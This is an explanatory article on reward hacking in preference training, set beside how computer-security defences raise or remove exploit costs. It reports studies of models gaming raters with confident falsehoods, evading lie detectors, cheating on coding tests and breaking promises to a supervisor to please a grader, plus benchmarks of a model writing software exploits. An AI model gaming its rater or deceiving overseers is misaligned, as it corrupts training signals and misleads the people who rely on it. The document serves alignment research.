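# Raising the cost of an exploit versus removing it in preference training

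## What is the difference between making an exploit costly and removing it?

Preference training steers a language model towards answers people prefer. Raters compare or score the model's answers, and training makes the well-scored kind more likely. Some answers score well because they mislead the rater, for instance by confidently stating a falsehood, and training makes those more likely too. This type of answer is an exploit, and the usual remedy is a better rater. For decades, people in computer security have faced the question of whether a fix like this removes an exploit or only makes it harder to use.

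Some C programs copy a user's text into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. Text that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft it to make the machine run the attacker's own code. Address space layout randomisation makes this harder by shuffling where the program's parts sit in memory. The bug remains, but the attacker has to guess which address to aim at, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes the overflow, so even a correct guess doesn't help the attacker, because the language's rules do not let a program write past the end of a buffer.

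The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee reported in *Memory Safety* (2023), written for the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that randomised addresses and similar techniques succeeded in "temporarily driving up costs for exploitation" but did not disrupt the writing of exploits overall. Its evidence is that the number of known memory exploits kept growing, with 2023 on course for a record. This is only suggestive, because nobody knows how the count would have grown without the defences. The report also makes a more useful distinction here, between probabilistic protections, which make an attack unlikely to work, and deterministic protections, which rule it out. Google (2024) makes a similar distinction in its history of Android security, and reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 as new code moved to memory-safe languages.

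Even removing a class of flaw has limits. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) estimates about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, and about 0.2 per million lines of its Rust code. The Rust figure comes from one bug in about five million lines, caught before release. The bug was in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers may do things the language otherwise forbids, and an ordinary mitigation in the memory allocator had already made it unexploitable. Rust also does not prevent logic errors. Saying a flaw has been removed is therefore a claim about one class of flaw within stated limits, but it is still much stronger than saying the flaw is hard to exploit.

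In preference training, an exploit is a type of answer that the rater scores above its true quality, so training can reinforce it. *Raising the cost* of an exploit means making it rarer, harder to carry out or less often accepted, while some version of it still scores higher than an honest answer. *Removing* an exploit means changing the rating process so that no version of it does. The rater can still make errors under this definition, as long as exploiting them gives no advantage over answering honestly.

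### How preference training works

The standard recipe, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begins with a model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers fine-tune it on example questions and answers until it replies to a question instead of merely continuing the text. This gives the starting *policy*, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. For any prompt, every possible answer has some probability, and sampling draws one answer according to those probabilities.

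Next the developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one or gives each a score. The rater may be a person, a person helped by a model, or a model alone.

Later training produces far more answers than people can read, so the developers fit a *reward model* to the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Fitting adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers predicts which one the rater chose. Under the usual formula, a one-point gap means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for this kind of training.

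In the next step, the *policy update*, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This repeats many times. Each score applies to the whole answer, so if nine sound sentences and one false assurance together earn a high score, the update reinforces all ten.

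An exploit can enter this loop without any intent to deceive. Suppose a prompt asks something the model does not know. Most of the sampled answers are hedged or muddled, but one is wrong, confident in tone, and backed by a plausible reference. A hurried rater prefers it. From this choice and others like it, the reward model learns to give high scores to confident wording and references, even in answers no rater saw. The policy update then makes such answers more probable. They score well again in the next round, and their share grows.

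Preference training can go wrong in the rater's judgements or in what the reward model learns from them, and better raters help only with the first. A reward model can learn the wrong criterion from correct judgements because the same choices fit several explanations. If raters prefer thorough answers that happen to be long, for example, the reward model may learn to reward length. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, treat this as one of two basic causes of reward hacking. The other is the difficulty of constraining the policy by the right amount during the update. Both would remain even with a flawless rater. Some developers skip the reward model and use a judge's verdict directly as the reward, which exposes the policy to the judge's own mistakes.

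### Four quantities that decide an exploit's fate

*Propensity* is how often the starting policy produces a given type of answer, before any training on the reward. It does not depend on whether raters see the answers.

The *acceptance rate*, or false-positive rate, is how often the rater passes a given type of bad answer as good. It can be high for some model judges. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) submitted junk strings to several judges as answers to 471 mathematics problems. One judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of the problems. The model it was built from accepted the brace on 13%, and a third judge, xVerify, accepted no junk string on more than 0.4%.

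Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy produces it and the rater accepts it, so propensity and acceptance rate matter together. Lyu and colleagues call the product of the two *exposure*, and multiply it by the number of answers sampled in each training step to get the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

*Advantage* is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers it is compared with. Suppose the policy gives eight answers to one prompt and a pass is worth 1 point. If one answer passes, the average is 0.125 and the passing answer has an advantage of 0.875. If seven pass, the average is 0.875 and each of them has an advantage of 0.125. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage affects by how much. An accepted exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on prompts where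 honest attempts usually fail.

The *KL penalty* is a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The higher the penalty's coefficient, the closer the model stays to where it began and the less freely it can pursue reward. The penalty is the same for a shift towards accurate answers as for an equally large shift towards misleading ones. For this reason, Miao and colleagues consider it a blunt instrument that curbs exploits but also leaves less room for real improvement.

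### What better raters change

A developer can improve raters' judgments by giving them more time, training them, supplying them with critiques written by a model, or running an automatic detector that flags suspect answers for a closer look. Each method mainly lowers the rate at which raters accept the exploit, and each still lets different cases through.

With more time, raters can look up the reference, rerun the code or redo the arithmetic, so they accept fewer of the false claims that can be exposed in the time allowed. An extra ten minutes changes little for a claim that would take a specialist a week to refute, so the false claims that raters still accept are the ones that take too long to check.

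Training teaches raters to recognise particular tricks, such as a confident tone, an invented citation, or a long answer that never addresses the question. It works on tricks somebody has already noticed. Raters still accept a trick missing from the training material about as often as before, and they might even accept it more often if they come to treat the absence of known tricks as a sign of quality.

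With model-written critiques, a second model points out faults in an answer before the rater judges it. The rater is less likely to accept a flawed answer if the critic finds the fault and the rater believes the critique, but the acceptance rate doesn't change for faults that both tend to miss.

Detectors are the easiest of the four to quantify. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer, and estimates whether the answer is a lie. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller who recognises the lies. The rest go to a cheap labeller who, by assumption, prefers an undetected lie to the truth. With its threshold set most strictly against false alarms, the classifier caught about 35% of lies. When it was allowed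 to wrongly flag a quarter of truthful answers, it caught 99.8%. A developer can therefore let fewer lies through by paying for more expert reviews, but Cundy and Gleave write that the approach "does not remove the incentive to lie". Their scheme gives an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. Better detection makes undetected lies rarer, but each one still earns more than a truthful answer.

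With one exception, none of these measures acts directly on propensity. Developers sometimes fine-tune the starting policy on the answers that raters chose, as Cundy and Gleave did, and a better rater then also affects how often the policy produces the exploit at the outset. The KL penalty is a separate setting.

A rater that is more accurate overall can still be more vulnerable to a given exploit. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the judge that accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems had higher overall accuracy (0.979) than the judge that accepted it on 13% (0.933). Replacing the less accurate judge with the more accurate one would have raised the exploit's acceptance rate almost fivefold. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this weakness because it is averaged over ordinary answers, which hardly ever consist of a lone brace.

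### From 40% to 10%

Suppose a rater accepts a certain kind of persuasive false answer 40% of the time. The developer gives the rater more time and a detector, and the rate falls to 10%. Suppose also that the policy gives this kind of answer once in a hundred, and that each training step samples 256 answers, the figure Lyu and colleagues used. An average step then contains about 2.6 of these false answers. The rater rewards about one of them per step before the improvement and about one every four steps afterwards. Over 300 steps, if the policy doesn't change, that makes roughly 300 rewarded false answers before the improvement and 77 after.

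The improvement can be read as deterring the exploit, since nine attempts in ten now fail and a person who depended on it would give it up. It can also be read as making the exploit four times rarer without removing it. Seventy-seven times in the run, the training process still receives a signal that a persuasive falsehood is a good answer.

The choice between these readings depends on who pays for the search. A person attacking a computer system loses time and money and risks discovery with each failed attempt, and the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee notes that attackers who need near certainty may give up when the odds are poor. In preference training, the developer pays for every sampled answer, and sampling continues whether or not the exploit succeeds. The policy can't run out of budget or move to another target. A rejected falsehood does become slightly less probable, which is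 a kind of penalty, but its size relative to the gain from an accepted falsehood depends on the mathematics of the update.

A 10% acceptance rate can also arise in more than one way. The rater may accept any given falsehood of this kind one time in ten, depending on mood and attention. These are *random errors*, with no pattern that a policy could learn. Or the rater may always reject nine variants of the falsehood and always accept the tenth. That is a *systematic error*, one that recurs on a recognisable kind of answer. The average is the same, but one version of the exploit still works every time, and the measured acceptance rate will rise again as training shifts the policy towards that version. An average can easily hide this. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for a single string could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from its average over the family of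 similar strings.

The 10% figure also doesn't show by itself whether the exploit has been removed in the sense defined above, because removal depends on how much reward the honest alternative gets. A falsehood that passes 10% of the time does worse than an honest attempt on a question the policy answers correctly 80% of the time, but it is the best option on a question where honest attempts pass only 2% of the time.

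### Models in the rater's place

Most controlled experiments on these questions use no human raters. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a model judge's verdict as its only reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trains smaller reward models on its preferences. Cundy and Gleave replaced the labeller with a probability rule that depends only on whether the answer is true and whether the detector fired. They list this as a limitation and suggest using smaller language models or real human feedback in later work.

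Experimenters have good reasons to use a stand-in for human raters. Human ratings are slow and expensive, and an experimenter must know the true quality of every answer to tell whether a policy is exploiting the rater. A stand-in also lets the experimenter repeat the same run with one thing changed.

Using model judges in place of human raters mostly limits what the numbers can show. Hardly anyone would accept a lone brace as the solution to a mathematics problem, and model judges may not be swayed by a warm, well-written paragraph that would persuade a person. Acceptance rates measured on judges are therefore a poor guide to acceptance rates for people. A fixed judge also repeats its mistakes, whereas human raters disagree with one another, get tired, and may grow suspicious after seeing the same trick many times. More of their errors may therefore be random, and some of their systematic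 errors may be short-lived, which would make experiments with judges too pessimistic about people. Persuasion biases these experiments in the opposite direction, because a policy trained on human approval can find weaknesses that no judge has, and a labeller simulated by a probability rule cannot be persuaded at all.

The mechanism found in experiments with model judges carries over to human raters better than the rates do. A policy update uses only the score, not its source, so a mistake that recurs on a recognisable kind of answer has the same effect on training whether a person or a program makes it. Some developers also train on a model judge's preferences, and for them these experiments test the actual rater. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such preferences among the common forms of training data, noting that they scale well but may carry over the judge's biases.

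## Why does a higher cost stop some human attackers?

The idea that a defence can work by being expensive to beat is older than computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) took it from analysts of physical security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The cost of getting round a mechanism is its *work factor*, which a designer should compare with the resources of a potential attacker.

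Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. Someone entering a guess at a terminal every ten seconds would need about 53 days without a break to try them all, so the password may be good enough against that person. A large computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. The password's strength depends on the attacker's equipment, which the designer doesn't control.

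Saltzer and Schroeder kept the work factor separate from their eight main design principles and warned that it applies to computers "only imperfectly". An attacker can guess a password by working through a list of known length, but systematic trying will never defeat many other protections. The attacker has to wait for hardware to fail or find a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate how long that would take. A buffer overflow is a mistake of this kind, so anyone who claims that a defence raises the cost of exploiting one is usually talking about a quantity nobody has measured.

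### The attacker's sum

An attacker who is in it for the money goes ahead only if

*p* × *G* > *S* + *E*

where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *G* is the gain if it does, *S* is the cost of searching for a way in and *E* is the cost of carrying the attack out.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a break-in is worth $20,000 and works half the time, and that finding a bug costs $6,000 and the attack itself $1,000. The expected gain is $10,000 against a total cost of $7,000, so the attack is profitable. If the defender randomises the program's memory layout and the chance of success falls to one in ten, the expected gain drops to $2,000, and a sensible attacker stays away even though the bug is still there. The defender could instead force the attacker to find a second bug. If that doubles the search cost and leaves the chance of success at one half, the total cost rises to $13,000 for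 an expected gain of $10,000, and the attack is again not worth doing.

The number of targets also matters, because the attacker pays for the search once and can reuse the result. Against *n* similar targets, the condition becomes *n* × (*p* × *G* − *E*) > *S*. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each attempt brings in $2,000 on average and costs $1,000, so six targets repay the search and each further target adds profit. If one in twenty-five succeeds, each attempt brings in $800 on average and still costs $1,000, so more targets increase the loss. A defence that pushes the average return on an attempt below its cost therefore works against any number of targets, but one that only makes the search more expensive stops working once an attacker has enough targets to recover that cost.

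The gain also varies from one attacker to another. An intelligence service that values one particular machine at $1 million expects $100,000 from an attack that works one time in ten, so the $7,000 cost that turned the thief away is small by comparison.

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why so many weaknesses go unused. Most Internet users get through each year unharmed, even though nearly all of them have a weak link somewhere and an attacker needs only one. The paper argues that someone who attacks users in bulk has to make a profit on average over all of them. For example, knowing the name of a user's dog will occasionally get an attacker into that user's bank account. Suppose that finding out the name takes $2 worth of effort, that it opens one account in a thousand, and that an account yields $500 (these figures are invented). Attacking a million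 users would then take $2 million worth of effort and bring in $500,000. Nobody attempts this because it loses money, even though it would work on a thousand of the accounts.

Some attackers spend effort on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares them with attackers whose costs hardly depend on the number of victims, and who can therefore reach orders of magnitude more users. To make up for this, the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth more than average and whose value is visible from outside. Most people are safe from this attacker because they aren't worth the effort, but this doesn't protect the few who are.

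### Flaws found and flaws exploited at Microsoft

If cost deters attackers, there should be many flaws but few attacks, and Microsoft's records fit that pattern. In the conference talk *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, Microsoft security specialist Weston (2016) counted the flaws the company patched each year that let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. He also counted how many of them were known to have been exploited within 30 days of the patch.

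| Year | Flaws patched | Exploited within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 111 | 18 | 16% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

The share continued to fall, reaching 2–3% according to BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019), an account of a later talk by Matt Miller of Microsoft's Security Response Center.

Weston credits Microsoft's investment in mitigations, which raise the cost of an exploit, but the size of the decline depends on the starting year. The number of exploited flaws fell by 70% from its 2010 peak but was no lower than in 2007. The share of flaws that were exploited dropped after 2007 only because Microsoft patched almost four times as many. Attackers would probably never have found some of those extra flaws, so patching them lowered the share without making attacks any harder. The counts also leave out attacks that nobody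 noticed. Microsoft itself partly attributed the fall between 2010 and 2013 to changes in the market for vulnerabilities.

Comparing versions of Windows gives a better measure of the defences' own effect. Miller looked at zero-days, attacks on flaws for which no patch yet exists, from 2015 to 2019. Only 38% of them worked against the latest version of Windows, according to TechRadar's *Zero-day defenses are a good reason why you need the latest version*. Even this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the defences, because some attackers presumably chose to write exploits for the older versions their targets used.

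Mark Dowd, founder of the vulnerability research firm Azimuth Security, estimated that an attacker in the early 2000s could get the desired result from a browser flaw within a week, according to Threatpost. By his estimate, later defences raised that to about two to four weeks. Sandboxes, which isolate a compromised program from the rest of the machine, added the most time because the attacker needs further flaws to get out. Needing several flaws also makes an attack less reliable: if each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work together only about half the time. Dowd's figures are one expert's estimate, but they suggest that development came to take two to four times as long. That increase is enough to deter attackers whose profit was thin, but few others.

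Miller (2020) concluded that exploiting Microsoft's software had become more expensive and that many attackers had moved to tactics with a better return, such as phishing for passwords. Dowd expected attackers to turn to connected household and industrial devices that have none of these protections. Counts of exploited Windows flaws therefore overstate how much crime the defences prevented, though they fairly measure how well the defences protected Windows.

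### How a raised cost wears away

Defences of this kind have often turned out weaker than people thought. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert found that many defences against memory errors are fragile, meaning they are liable to fail when an assumption about where they run, who attacks them or what runs alongside them is false or only partly true. For example, researchers took more than a decade to show that randomising a program's code couldn't by itself stop attacks that reuse that code. Anyone who estimated the cost of beating that defence in the meantime would probably have overestimated it.

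A defence can also weaken when its environment changes. For two decades, designers of defences for ordinary processors have been able to rely on certain basic memory protections that modern graphics processors still lack. A defence moved from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor may lose protections it depends on, even if its code is unchanged.

Jacobs and colleagues model an attack as a graph. Each node is a capability the attacker might have, each edge is an action that leads from one capability to another, and a defence blocks certain edges. If a path to the attacker's goal remains open, the defence has a gap, and only the cost of following that path protects the program. The model leaves out this cost because its attacker has the source code and can run the program as often as they like. It therefore counts a defence as beatable even if beating it takes more resources than most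 real attackers have.

In 2019, Ben Hawkes, who led Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, wrote that browser mitigations had stalled technically and that the best exploit development was "ahead of the curve for now". PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* quotes him welcoming Microsoft's acceptance that mitigations and sandboxes alone would not solve the problem.

### What removal costs

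Miller proposed writing less software in C and C++. To show how easily mistakes happen in those languages, he described a memory bug that he, a specialist in these defences, had put into the Windows kernel in 2016. His slides compare two safer languages, Rust and C#. Rust completely rules out reads and writes outside a memory block, use of freed or uninitialised memory, confusion between data types, and clashes between threads using the same memory. It only partly prevents arithmetic overflow. C# handles overflow better but thread clashes worse, and Miller considered it unsuitable for much systems software.

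Android's move to Rust, described earlier, is the best evidence that this works in practice, but the move was slow. After five years, memory errors still made up about a quarter of the system's vulnerabilities.

Money is another obstacle. A language such as Rust could eliminate the memory errors that cause about 70% of vulnerabilities, but Weston, by then Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, told a conference in August 2026 that expense had been part of the difficulty. CIO Dive, which reported the speech, also describes efforts to reduce it: a Microsoft tool that uses language models to fix errors in Rust code, and a US defence research programme to translate old C code into Rust automatically.

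Developers can sometimes remove flaws without switching to a new programming language. In 2015 Microsoft changed its Edge browser to wipe a discarded object from memory at once but release the space only when nothing refers to it any more. Weston listed this among the changes meant to eliminate whole classes of flaw. Edge also dropped old features such as ActiveX and VBScript, so attackers could no longer exploit flaws in them, but people who still depended on those features lost them too.

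Removing a weakness only partway can even create a new one. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study in which researchers rewrote parts of a C or C++ program in Rust. The program was already protected by a check on where its execution could jump. Each protection works on its own, but in the mixed program a memory error in the remaining C or C++ code could corrupt data that the Rust code relied on, making the attack that both protections were meant to prevent possible again.

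### When searching gets cheaper

Much of the cost that mitigations impose is skilled labour, which AI systems have started to supply. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release largely because of its skill at writing exploits.

Two of the tests start with a known flaw. ExploitBench contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy and the patch, and has up to 300 turns to build a working exploit. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine process on 21 of the 41. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did it twice with proprietary tooling. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used software, and gives the model two hours for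 each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded on 15.

In the third test, each model first had to find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, and then steal the money in a simulation. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model.

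Defences that rely on tedium can deter human experts without stopping a model, as one V8 result illustrates. The publicly known exploits for a particular flaw worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a plan that one of ExploitBench's creators and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex to be worth the work.

These results need cautious reading because Anthropic was testing its own model, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results on their benchmark. The ExploitGym runs had optional defences switched off, so comparing their two hours with Dowd's two to four weeks would be unfair. The tests also measure what a model can do within fixed limits, not what each exploit costs. Still, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ran ExploitGym under the same limits, and the tenfold rise in successes means that models can now achieve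 far more in the same two hours.

Other evidence points to the same change. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview narrowed the gap in hacking ability between people with no technical expertise and those at apprentice level, according to CyberScoop. In his August speech, Weston said that attackers exploit only about 90 of the tens of thousands of recorded flaws each year, and that this scarcity "is being undermined as we speak". Microsoft's tools had found more than 200 flaws in its version of Linux and automatically produced demonstration attacks for 182 of them. Many of these attacks were fully working exploits.

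In the invented example, suppose AI cuts the cost of the search from $6,000 to $500. At odds of one in ten, the attacker now spends $1,500 to gain an expected $2,000 from a single target, so the attack pays even though the bug and the defence haven't changed. At odds of one in twenty-five, the attack loses money even if the search is free, because each attempt costs more than it is expected to bring in. That protection fails only if AI also makes attempts cheaper or more reliable, and the V8 exploit suggests that it can make them more reliable. If there is no bug to find, a cheaper search doesn't help the attacker.

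Defenders can use the same tools. According to Anthropic's product page *Defend at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find hidden bugs in Firefox and fixed 271 of them in one release, more than twenty times its monthly average. Each fix removes one flaw, but new mistakes in the same programming language can still create others, so defenders have to keep fixing bugs as new code is written.

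### Four assumptions behind deterrence

In the cases where a higher cost stopped attackers, the same four things were true of the attacker. We can check whether they are also true of a policy in training.

1. The attacker pays. Search and execution cost them time or money, and failure may cost more than that. Saltzer and Schroeder mention an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet: a thief can get in, but only by leaving damage that the owner will see. A thief who fears discovery has to count it as part of the price.

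2. The attacker has a budget. Typing 456,976 passwords deters someone who has only evenings and weekends. It means nothing to an attacker with a fast computer, and a national intelligence service can pay for most of what Dowd describes.

3. The attacker has alternatives. When British banks introduced chip cards with PINs, fraud in shops fell, and criminals quickly began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks, as *The Iterated Weakest Link* recounts. The defence worked for the shops partly because the fraudsters had somewhere else to go. An attacker with only one possible target would have more reason to persist.

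4. The attacker can stop. Someone has to compare the likely return with the cost, before starting or after a run of failures, and be able to give up. The dog's-name attack never happens at scale because somebody can see in advance that it would lose money. A burglar who could not help trying every door would get no such warning, and would sooner or later find the one that was open.

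## What does a policy in training pay for searching?

Unlike a burglar, a policy in training doesn't pay for its own attempts or decide when to give up. The developer pays for its samples, and the update rule changes its parameters to favor whichever answers win. A failed attempt at an exploit at most makes that kind of answer a little less likely.

### Who pays for a failed attempt

A training run by Lyu and colleagues sampled 76,800 answers (300 steps of 256) and took 4.8 hours on average on a single GPU, or a little under a quarter of a second per answer, including judging. The developer generates these answers to teach the model mathematics, but each one is also an attempt at an exploit that requires no extra computation. Runs in which an exploit took over finished in about 2.7 hours, compared with 5.5 to 7 for the others, because the exploits made the answers shorter.

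A better rater costs the developer more money but adds no expense for the policy. The developer can stop a run after noticing an exploit, but failed attempts to find one give little reason to stop because they look like ordinary wrong answers.

A failed answer doesn't always become less likely either. Lyu and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt, here in groups of eight. If all eight fail, the average reward is zero, every advantage is zero, and the update leaves each answer as likely as before. Suppose a group contains seven honest attempts and one exploit, which the rater rejects. If honest attempts at the prompt pass 2% of the time, all seven also fail in 87% of such groups, and the exploit becomes no less likely. If they pass 80% of the time, at least one of the seven almost always passes, and the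 exploit becomes less likely. GRPO therefore penalises failed exploits mainly on prompts the policy could have answered honestly.

### Does the policy want the reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policies trained with policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, usually do not try to get reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. He imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen habits such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button changes its parameters, it still has no reason to press it, because training never strengthened any thought about the button.

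Turner also answers the objection that training selects for policies with high reward. If reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about friends and food, so selecting for a quantity doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

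The replies under Turner's post are mostly about how often reward and the intended task differ during training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will outperform one of trying to do the task, and that gradient descent will then favour it. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, preferred to say that an agent won't *necessarily* maximise reward. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want the task, the reward, or both, and an agent that wants the task might never explore the cases where they differ. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when the two always differ slightly. His example was training on human feedback, where a model can almost always score slightly better by working out what the human will rate highest.

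Finnveden's point applies most directly to preference training, where exploits are exactly those gaps. But it doesn't show that gradient descent finds the rater-modelling strategy, and Byrnes replied that details such as regularisation could favour a policy with slightly lower reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, records a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

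Some of the disagreement is about what counts as wanting. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a motivation as a pattern in a model's behaviour that favours actions the model believes will lead to some result. This definition does not imply that the network has a distinct component corresponding to a desire. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning, but several similar motives also fit that description.

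The strongest recent evidence comes from a behavioural test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping that promise and finishing a coding task.

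The experiment used checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards task completion, and 24% when they said it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On neutral coding style choices, such as quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

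This result supports the view that reinforcement learning can make a policy more attentive to its rater. But it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the experimenters had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. It also doesn't quite meet Turner's definition, because a model that breaks a promise to finish a task still finishes the task. Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. They measured whether beliefs about the grader change behaviour.

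A policy with no model of the rater finds an exploit only if that kind of answer happens to come up among its samples. A policy that works out what the rater rewards could deliberately produce an exploit that chance sampling would almost never reach, and could reuse it on other kinds of prompt. Training on exploits may encourage a policy to work out what the rater rewards. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its answers shifted towards the grader's stated preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

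Such a policy might also be deterred in the ordinary sense. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise if it believed the grader valued honesty, so a policy that knows a rater catches a particular exploit might not try it. The deterrence would depend on the policy's beliefs about the rater, so it would not prevent exploits the policy expected the rater to miss.

### How an exploit spreads if it pays

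An exploit can spread whether or not the policy aims for reward, as a small model shows. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of answer, an exploit and an honest attempt, and the exploit makes up a share *p* of the policy's answers. Let *D* be the exploit's average reward minus the honest attempt's. If the rater gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, *D* is the exploit's pass rate minus the honest attempt's pass rate.

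The policy has an adjustable number, called a *logit*, for each kind of answer. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. With two answers, the probabilities depend only on *x*, the exploit's logit minus the honest answer's. If *p* is the probability of the exploit, its odds *p*/(1−*p*) equal *e*^*x*.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for this setting. Each answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The average reward lies *pD* above the honest reward, so the exploit's advantage is (1−*p*)*D* and the honest answer's is −*pD*. Multiplied by their probabilities, these become +*p*(1−*p*)*D* and −*p*(1−*p*)*D*, so *x* grows at the rate 2*Dp*(1−*p*). A small change in *x* changes *p* by *p*(1−*p*)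 times as much, which gives

d*p*/d*t* = 2*D* *p*²(1−*p*)²

Here, a rare exploit spreads slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom produces it, so training raises its logit only a little, and a given increase in the logit barely changes a probability that is already close to zero.

Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures each step by how much the distribution of answers changes, removes one of these effects. It moves each logit by the advantage alone. The difference *x* then grows at the constant rate *D*, and

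d*p*/d*t* = *D* *p*(1−*p*)

This is the equation for logistic growth. Both equations can be solved exactly. Write *O* for the initial odds against the exploit, (1−*p*)/*p*. The exploit fills half of all answers after (*O* − 1/*O* + 2 ln *O*)/2*D* units of time under plain policy gradient, and after (ln *O*)/*D* under natural policy gradient. With *D* = 0.5:

| Exploit's starting share | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
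|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 13.8 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 18.4 |

One unit is one update at a learning rate of 1. Mei and colleagues prove their results for a learning rate of 0.4, so 108 units take about 270 updates and 1,013 units take about 2,500.

Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the delay by almost ten under plain policy gradient but adds only 4.6 units under natural policy gradient. Cutting *D* to a tenth makes the delay ten times longer under both. Nearly all answers still end up using the exploit as long as *D* is positive, but if *D* is negative the exploit dies out, however common it was at the start.

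The algorithms developers use match neither equation exactly. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, which is closer to plain policy gradient.

Under plain policy gradient, an exploit also disappears more slowly when it is rare. With *D* = −0.5, an exploit at 0.1% takes about 1,000 units to fall to 0.05%, compared with about 1.4 under natural policy gradient. An exploit that the rater now rejects can therefore survive at a low level for a long time and start growing again if *D* turns positive, for instance because the prompts get harder.

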